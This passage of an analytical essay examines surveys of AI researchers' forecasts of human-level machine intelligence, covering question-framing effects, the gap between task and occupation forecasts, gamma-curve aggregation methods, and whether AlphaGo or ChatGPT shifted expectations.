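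The evidence that the format matters is only moderately strong for HLMI alone. In Grace and colleagues' regression, people in the fixed-probabilities framing, who answered in years, expected HLMI to take about 29% less time, but the margin of error runs from 1% less to 49% less. The effect is convincing because it recurs so often. For example, people who gave years thought AI would have a 90% chance of handling telephone banking as well as human operators within 10 years, while people who gave probabilities put that chance at 40%.

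Grace and colleagues report that wording affected the answers to all their forecasting questions. The direction of the effect was not always the same. The medians for transcribing speech and for translating a newly discovered language were somewhat earlier in the fixed-years framing. Only about 17 people answered each version of these questions, so a few exceptions are to be expected.

Later surveys found the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues write that the fixed-probabilities framing made forecasts for human-level AI 57% shorter in a 2019 survey, but their regression coefficient implies that the forecasts were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities framing gave 17 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and the fixed-years framing gave 34 years.

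Nobody has established why this happens. One possible reason is that people who think HLMI may never arrive have no good way to answer in the fixed-probabilities framing. Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents a box marked "never", and 4% ticked it for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. The 2016 survey had no such box. A sceptic could enter 0% three times in the fixed-years framing, but in the fixed-probabilities framing had to type an enormous number or leave the question blank. If sceptics left it blank, the remaining answers would be skewed towards earlier dates.

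But this can explain only a small part of the gap. If the 4% of people with the latest dates dropped out, the new median would be the old 48th percentile, which is usually very close to the old median. Another possible explanation is that people write small numbers when they are unsure, which produces a late forecast when the answer is a probability but an early one when it is a number of years. The survey did not test either explanation.

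### Tasks or occupations

The choice between HLMI and occupations made a much bigger difference. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for full automation of labor. (The paper's table has 100 years instead of 90, with no explanation.) In the fixed-years framing, people gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance, a difference Grace described as "a factor of a thousand".

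The contradiction appears even for a single job. Respondents asked about occupations gave a 50% chance of automating an AI researcher's work within 50 years, which is ten years later than the other group's date for machines that could do everything.

The jobs version and the tasks version also differed in several other ways, so thinking about jobs may not be what made people more cautious.

| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
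|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Assumption about the future | No major disruption to science | None stated |
| Questions immediately before | None | Dates for four occupations, then for one likely to be among the last |
| Last date in the fixed-years framing | 40 years | 50 years |

Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The people asked about full automation could therefore allow for a world war or a ban on AI research. This could make their forecasts somewhat later, but it can't account for a thousandfold difference. Someone who gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years without a disruption would, after allowing for disruptions, lower that to 0.01% only if they thought a disruption in that time was at least 99.9% likely.

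The typo does not explain the gap either. It prevents an exact comparison of the last answers, but the median chance of HLMI was already 30% at 40 years and could only have been higher at 50, while the median for full automation at 50 years was just 3%. Zhang and colleagues later kept the 40-year date for the people they contacted again, so that they could compare the answers, and AI Impacts (2022) also has it in the questionnaire for its second round.

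The remaining possible explanations are how respondents understood the words and which questions came first. People may think of a "task" as something short and well defined, like folding laundry, and of an "occupation" as a long and messy combination of tasks. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the milestones, warning that AI should be able to do "math research" as a narrow task before the job of math researcher is automated. If respondents imagined a list of short tasks when they read about HLMI, they were forecasting something easier than the definition required.

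The earlier questions probably affected the answers as well. Respondents gave a median of 100 years until a 50% chance that the occupation they had named as one of the last to become automatable would be so, then 90 years for all occupations. In the fixed-years framing, the chances within 50 years were 3.5% for the late occupation and 3% for all occupations. Many people seem to have carried over the answer they had just given for the hardest job they could think of. This is sensible, since the last job determines the date for all jobs. People who were asked directly about HLMI had no such prompt and may not have considered which task would be hardest.

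If so, the later forecast is the more carefully considered one. But respondents may also have focused on a job such as judge, which people might not want machines to do, and let that reluctance influence their answer despite the instruction to ignore adoption. The data are consistent with both explanations. The gap was still more than sixty years in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and in 2025 Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused it.

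The team could have separated the causes without finding more respondents. Three choices (tasks or occupations, with or without the assumption about disruption, with or without the questions on particular jobs) make eight versions. With 352 people spread evenly across them, each version would get only 44, but every comparison could still use the whole sample. To measure the effect of the assumption, the team would compare the 176 people who saw it with the 176 who did not, because the other two choices would be balanced between the groups. The main drawback would be the time needed for half of the respondents to answer the long series of questions on particular jobs.

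### From three answers to one curve

The different formats produced different kinds of answers, so the team needed a way to combine them. It first turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. Each answer gives one point on the curve. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the points might be 10% at 15 years, 50% at 40 years and 90% at 100 years, which were the median answers for HLMI.

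Next, the team drew a smooth curve near the points. It used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at 0% and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve. The shape controls how sharply it rises relative to its length, and the scale stretches it over more or fewer years. When the shape is 2, the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is:

1 − (1 + *t*/scale) × e^(−*t*/scale)

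With a scale of 24 years, this gives 13% at 15 years, 50% at 40 years and 92% at 100 years, close but not identical to the median answers. A computer tries different shapes and scales and keeps the pair with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the curve and the three points.

Finally, the team averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each year. Suppose a second respondent's curve has the same shape but a scale of 48 years, so it takes twice as long to reach each probability.

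| Years from the survey | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13% | 4% | 8% |
| 40 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 56 | 68% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 92% | 62% | 77% |

The first respondent's forecast reaches 50% at about 40 years and the second's at about 81. The average forecast reaches 50% at about 56 years, a little earlier than the midpoint of those two times.

Averaging probabilities gives people with very early forecasts a lot of influence when the overall chance is low. If one person in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive within 9 years and everyone else were certain that it would not, the average would be 10%, although nobody would have given that answer. Something like this seems to have happened in 2016. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years, but the median respondent put the 10% chance 15 years away in the fixed-probabilities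 framing and gave only a 1% chance within 10 years in the other framing. For full automation of labor, the aggregate reached 10% at 20 years, while the median in the fixed-probabilities framing was 50 years. The aggregate 10% dates therefore depend heavily on a minority and do not describe what a typical respondent expected.

### What the gamma curve adds

A curve with two adjustable numbers can usually match two points exactly, but not three. Adamczewski (2024) re-analysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the fitted curves sometimes badly misrepresented them. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. This happened partly because the fitting used squared gaps between the curve and the answers, which treats an error of ten percentage points near certainty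 as no worse than the same error near 50%. Adamczewski also points out that earlier analyses never justified choosing the gamma family.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through all three points, and the 2023 averages barely changed. This result is fairly credible because Adamczewski had developed the flexible curves as proprietary software and so probably had an interest in showing that they mattered.

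The gamma curve also assumes that the event eventually happens, so a 2016 respondent who thought HLMI had only a 60% chance of ever arriving would still get a curve that rose to 100%. Many researchers have doubted that human-level AI will ever arrive. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 50 of the 123 people who answered chose "never".

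The curve's shape matters mainly beyond the last point a person gave. For HLMI, most people's answers included or came fairly near a 50% chance, so little extrapolation was needed. Full automation needed much more. In the fixed-years framing, the last question was about 50 years, where the median answer was 3%. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 that passes through that point reaches 50% after about 310 years, while one with a shape of 5 reaches it after about 137 years. Both curves are within about half a percentage point of the median answers at 10 and 20 years, so those answers give little reason to prefer one. The paper's figure of 122 years for full automation therefore depends partly on the mathematics of the curve, in a way that the 45 years for HLMI does not.

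### Should the versions be combined?

Earlier surveys of HLMI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in that research on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two with equal weight in their aggregate forecast for HLMI.

Averaging the formats was reasonable because picking one would have been arbitrary, and readers can see the separate curves in the paper's appendix. But if both formats make people too optimistic, or both make them too cautious, the average will be wrong too. The average also depends on how many people the software assigned to each format. If two thirds of respondents had received the fixed-years framing, the headline date would probably have been later, even with no change in anyone's beliefs.

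The 32 milestones could provide evidence about which format works better, because the survey collected forecasts of each one in both formats. But that evidence would be weaker than the evidence from 32 independent tests. If AI progresses faster than most researchers expected, the format that produced earlier dates will look better on nearly every milestone, even if it would have done worse had progress been slower.

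The team did not combine the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that the aggregate HLMI forecast "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. Adamczewski argues for combining them because the two questions are nearly the same and readers tend to remember only one number. Of seven articles that cited dates from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Adamczewski adds that anyone who objects to mixing different questions should also object to mixing the two formats.

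That last argument is not fully convincing. The two formats concern the same event under the same assumptions, while HLMI and full automation differ in their wording, their assumptions and the questions that came before them. A combined date would also hide the second split's most important finding, that similar questions can produce answers fifty years apart. It would be better to give both dates whenever either appears. Adamczewski is right, though, that reporting only the HLMI date makes researchers' expectations look much more settled than they were.

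Zhang and colleagues instead changed how individual forecasts were combined. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers in the same way, but then drew one group curve using the median shape and the median scale. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts, and extreme answers affect it less. They had planned to average probabilities as in 2016, and they also report results from that method as a check.

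The new method can give odd results because the median shape and the median scale may come from different people. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 50, 60 and 10 years. Their curves reach a 50% chance at about 35, 101 and 37 years. A curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 50 years reaches 50% at about 84 years, far from the two respondents who nearly agree. Such mismatches may matter less with hundreds of respondents, but they aren't guaranteed to cancel out.

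For the 2016 answers, the new method gave 2058 as the date for a 50% chance of HLMI, close to the 2061 from averaging probabilities. In the 2019 data, the new method produced a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this steepness to the gamma curve's assumption that HLMI will eventually arrive.

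## Does it matter that the survey followed AlphaGo's victory?

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one between 9 and 15 March 2016. The survey's responses arrived 49 to 105 days after the last game. The match may have changed researchers' expectations, but the survey can't show by how much, or even whether it made their forecasts earlier or later.

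The result surprised people because they had expected computers to take much longer to beat the top Go players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that it would take about ten more years. Bostrom also suggested about a decade in *Superintelligence*, published that year. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

Machine learning researchers had some warning of the victory. In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. Some researchers probably revised their expectations then, so any effect of AlphaGo on the survey would have built up over several months of news.

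The questionnaire also mentioned AlphaGo and Lee by name. One milestone was for AI to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The question gave rough totals of a hundred million games for AlphaGo and 50,000 for Lee. Grace and colleagues report 42 answers, which together gave a 50% chance of AI reaching this milestone within about 18 years.

This reminder probably didn't affect the headline forecast, because respondents reached the milestones only after they had dated HLMI. It may have affected answers on the other three milestones that the same people dated, but those account for only about 126 of the 1,200 milestone answers. The direction of any effect is also hard to guess, because AlphaGo had beaten Lee but had played 2,000 times as many games, which makes its learning look slow.

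### Learning from the match or overreacting to it

People may change their forecasts after a striking event because they have learned something real about the pace of progress, or because the event comes to mind so easily that they give it too much weight for a while.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is progressing fast, with HLMI 30 years away, and a 70% chance that it is progressing slowly, with HLMI 70 years away. On average she expects to wait 58 years. She also thinks that AlphaGo had a 50% chance of beating Lee if progress is fast, but only a 10% chance if it is slow. After the match, her probability that progress is fast should rise to:

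(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 68%

Her expected wait then falls to 43 years, so a single match has justified a change of 15 years. But if she is still excited about the match when the survey arrives, she might answer 33 years, and the survey would record only that answer. Her forecast would have fallen by 25 years, 10 of them from overreaction that might disappear by the following spring.

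To measure either effect, the team would have needed answers from similar researchers who did not know about the match, and by May there were hardly any such researchers. The optional comment boxes might help a little. Under the rules in AI Impacts' printout, roughly 26 of the people who predicted when HLMI would arrive were given a box asking which considerations had mattered. Counting how many mentioned AlphaGo would show whether they had it in mind, but not what they would have predicted if they had not known about the match.

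If respondents overreacted to AlphaGo's victory, their forecasts about games should have been too early. The record up to January 2022 is mixed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of winning at poker by mid-2021 and of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033. AI reached these milestones in 2019 and 2020, respectively. But respondents expected AI to win at Angry Birds soonest of all, by about mid-2020, and it had not done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote.

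This is only weak evidence that respondents didn't overreact to AlphaGo's victory. A check in early 2022 could show that a forecast for 2033 was too late, but not that it was too early. Even a forecast that was too late might have been later without AlphaGo.

### Why the 2012–13 poll is not a baseline

Too much changed between Müller and Bostrom's poll and the 2016 survey for the earlier poll to serve as a "before" measurement. The 2016 survey defined HLMI more strictly and sampled conference authors instead of a mixture of four groups. Deep learning had also gone from just starting to win image recognition competitions in 2012 to dominating much of machine learning by 2016. An older poll that Müller and Bostrom mention is no better as a baseline. It had 35 respondents, all from a single conference in 2011, and their median date was 2050.

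The median HLMI date in the 2016 survey (2057) was later than in the earlier surveys (2050 at the latest). On AI Impacts' results page, Grace called this surprising given how much machine learning had progressed, but less so given the new definition of HLMI.

The later date does not show that AlphaGo's victory had no effect. A forecast of 2050 could have become 2057 because the stricter definition added 7 years and the victory had no effect, or because the definition added 20 years and the victory subtracted 13.

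The forecast date moved later between Müller and Bostrom's survey (roughly mid-century) and the 2016 survey (2061), then earlier in the 2023 round (2047). Much of the first change may come from a difference in definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these dates but describes "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates" across the surveys.

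### What the later rounds add

Later surveys could show whether forecasts drifted back after 2016, as they should if the excitement about AlphaGo was temporary, but they can't replace the missing measurement from before its victory.

| Surveys compared | Respondents | Definition of HLMI | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier surveys and 2016 | Different people | Stricter in 2016 | 2035–2050, then 2057 |
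| 2016 and 2019, panel | The same 49 people | Same | 2062, then 2076 |
| 2016 and 2019, new sample | Different people | Easier in 2019 | 2058, then 2060 |
| 2016 and 2022 | Mostly different people | Same | 2061, then 2060 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Mostly different people | Same | 2060, then 2047 |

The 2016 date differs between rows because the researchers calculated it in different ways or for different groups of people.

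The panel is the most useful of these comparisons because the same people answered the same question in the same format. Their forecast shifted to a date 14 years later, as it would if an initial overreaction had faded. But the change was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say this is probably because the panel was so small, though the panel's views may also not have changed.

Part of the shift could also come from people giving the same number of years as before. In 2016, 2062 was 46 years away, and anyone who still said "46 years" in 2019 was forecasting 2065. That would account for 3 of the 14 years. Disappointment with other areas of AI could explain some of the rest.

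The 2019 survey also followed a prominent AI victory. An AI system called Pluribus beat top human poker players that July, about two months before the survey opened. The gap between AlphaGo's victory and the 2016 survey was roughly the same. Go is more famous among AI researchers than poker, but the panel comparison is still between two surveys that each followed a striking win.

The panel's later HLMI date also did not reflect a general loss of confidence among researchers. In the new 2019 sample, forecasts for 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier, even though the 2019 question required a task to have been publicly achieved, not just to be feasible. The median probability that HLMI would be extremely good for humanity was 20% in both years. If AlphaGo had made researchers temporarily optimistic, these answers should have become less optimistic too.

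### From 2016 to 2022

Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, the HLMI date moved by only one year. Grace (2022), using a preliminary date of 2059, wrote that the forecast had become about eight years shorter, falling from 45 years away to 37. Both descriptions are correct, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. People who learn nothing surprising should keep the same date, so the one-year change better measures how far opinion moved.

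A stable date does not rule out a temporary AlphaGo effect. If the match had made the 2016 forecast five years too early, and later advances such as large language models had brought the date forward by six years, the result would be the same one-year change. The forecast for full automation of labor instead moved later, from 2138 to 2164, although only about a hundred people gave a date for it in 2016. Both changes are little evidence about the effect of one match, because six years of news came between the surveys and most of the respondents were different.

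In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that 15 had moved later. This could reflect an overreaction to AlphaGo wearing off, but some of the shift was unavoidable. For example, the 2016 respondents expected AI to win at Angry Birds within about three years, so anyone who thought in 2023 that it still couldn't had to give a later date.

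The 2022 round could have provided a second panel, because AI Impacts also sent it to everyone who had taken part in 2016. In the comments on Grace's post, one of the organisers reported only that 59% of this group wanted society to give safety research more priority, compared with 69% of the main sample. The organiser did not compare the group's answers with those it gave in 2016, or give its HLMI forecasts.

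### After ChatGPT

The largest change in the HLMI date across AI Impacts' own rounds came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Unlike the 2019 panel, these samples were large enough to show that the shift was real. Among respondents who answered in years, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, excluding the most extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years, with a margin of error from 7.6 to 17.4. Only about one of those years came from the time between the surveys.

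The wider range of conferences in 2023 does not explain the change, since respondents from the old and new venues gave almost the same HLMI date. But Grace and colleagues also mention two prominent open letters about AI safety and new government efforts to regulate AI. The surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of these or of other new AI systems.

The individual milestones provide better evidence. If language models were responsible, forecasts for language tasks should have moved more than forecasts for games or robots. Seven of the 32 milestones moved by a statistically significant amount, all of them earlier, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Five of the seven involve speech or text:

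- writing a bestseller
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- answering open-ended factual questions
- transcribing speech
- translating speech with the help of subtitled films.

None of the game-playing milestones moved significantly, and neither did folding laundry or assembling Lego.

This makes language models a plausible cause, but it does not show whether researchers learned from them or overreacted, because both would affect forecasts for language tasks most. If someone had asked researchers about the milestones before March 2016, the same test might have shown that AlphaGo changed forecasts for games more than forecasts for laundry. But AI Impacts believed that most of the milestones had never been forecast before the survey.

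The 2023 result shows that researchers' expectations can move by more than a decade in little over a year, so AlphaGo's victory could have affected the 2016 answers. But ChatGPT and its successors could do many different tasks, while AlphaGo could only play Go, so the size of their effect is a poor guide to the size of AlphaGo's. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but an annual survey can't separate the effect of one event from that of everything else that happened that year.

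### A panel from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a monthly survey of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. It could match answers from both rounds for 264 experts and superforecasters.

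The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The panel shows that the small rise in the average was the net result of larger changes in both directions, which two surveys of different people would not have revealed.

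These figures can't be added to the series of HLMI dates, because the repeated question was about impact and the experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming that it arrives this century, but the institute gives no earlier answers to compare it with. There was also too much AI news in the nine months between the surveys to attribute the change to any one event.

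### Did progress speed up?

In the 2016 survey, 67% of those asked about the pace of progress said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. (A table in the 2017 paper gives 65%.) This doesn't confirm that researchers had learned something real, because they answered in the same weeks after the match, and AlphaGo could have affected this answer as easily as the forecasts. People also tend to remember recent advances better than older ones.

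Grace and colleagues present the result as a belief about machine learning as a whole, but respondents judged only the area in which they had worked longest. For someone who worked on speech recognition, AlphaGo was not progress in their area. The median career was six years, so the second half of a typical respondent's career began in about 2013, and the years since then had brought plenty of progress besides AlphaGo.

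Most respondents in later rounds also said that progress had been faster in the second half (56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023), so the 2016 majority did not depend on AlphaGo being recent news. The match might have slightly raised the 2016 figure, which was higher, but only about a third of respondents got this question, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### How to measure the effect of an event

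The cleanest way to measure the match's effect would have been to invite researchers on randomly assigned dates before and after it. The two groups would then differ only by chance and by what had happened in between. Political scientists sometimes get a rougher version by accident, when an attack or a scandal happens during a survey, but people who answer early may differ from people who answer late.

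DeepMind announced the match with Lee in January, so unlike an attack, it was expected. A team with a finished questionnaire could have invited a random half of the authors in February and the other half in late March. The 2016 team was still collecting ideas for milestones on 30 March, so it could not realistically have done this. Comparing the two halves would also have missed any effect of the news about Fan Hui, which both would already have heard.

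Even with perfect timing, 259 answers on HLMI would have been too few to detect a moderate effect. The comparison between the two question formats in 2016 also split this sample roughly in half, so its margin of error is a good guide. The match would have had to shorten the expected wait by about 28%, or 13 years on a 45-year forecast, for the change to be distinguishable from chance. An effect of exactly that size would go undetected half the time. If every respondent had gone from 58 years to 43, like the researcher in the example, the change would more likely than not have gone undetected.

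The team invited people in stages, all after the match. Comparing answers from early May with those from late June could show whether any effect of the match was fading, though it is unclear whether the order of the invitations was random. Eight weeks may also be too short for an effect to fade much.

A panel would need fewer people, because each person's earlier answer serves as the baseline and lasting disagreements between people cancel out. Asking the same question before the event, shortly afterwards and a year later would also help distinguish learning from overreaction, because learning is more likely to last. This test isn't conclusive, since later news can reverse a sensible change of mind and people can stay wrong for years. Answering the same questions repeatedly may also make panellists think about AI more than their colleagues do.

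The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came close to providing a test of this kind in 2026. Its spring survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, asked panellists to forecast a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks, in hours of expert work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR published a result of just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Comparing forecasts from before and after that date would show how fast people react to such news, but only answers from the last few days could reflect it, and people who answer at the last minute may not be typical of the panel.

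The 2016 team could have tested for overreaction, without any advance planning, by showing a random half of respondents a short reminder of AlphaGo's victory just before the HLMI question. Nearly all of them already knew about the match, so the reminder would have added no new information, and earlier dates in that half would have suggested that a vivid example was influencing their forecasts too much. The survey did something similar by accident when its software randomly assigned the Go milestone to 42 people. Their answers to later questions could be compared with everyone else's, but only about 21 of them would have received the question on safety research, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.
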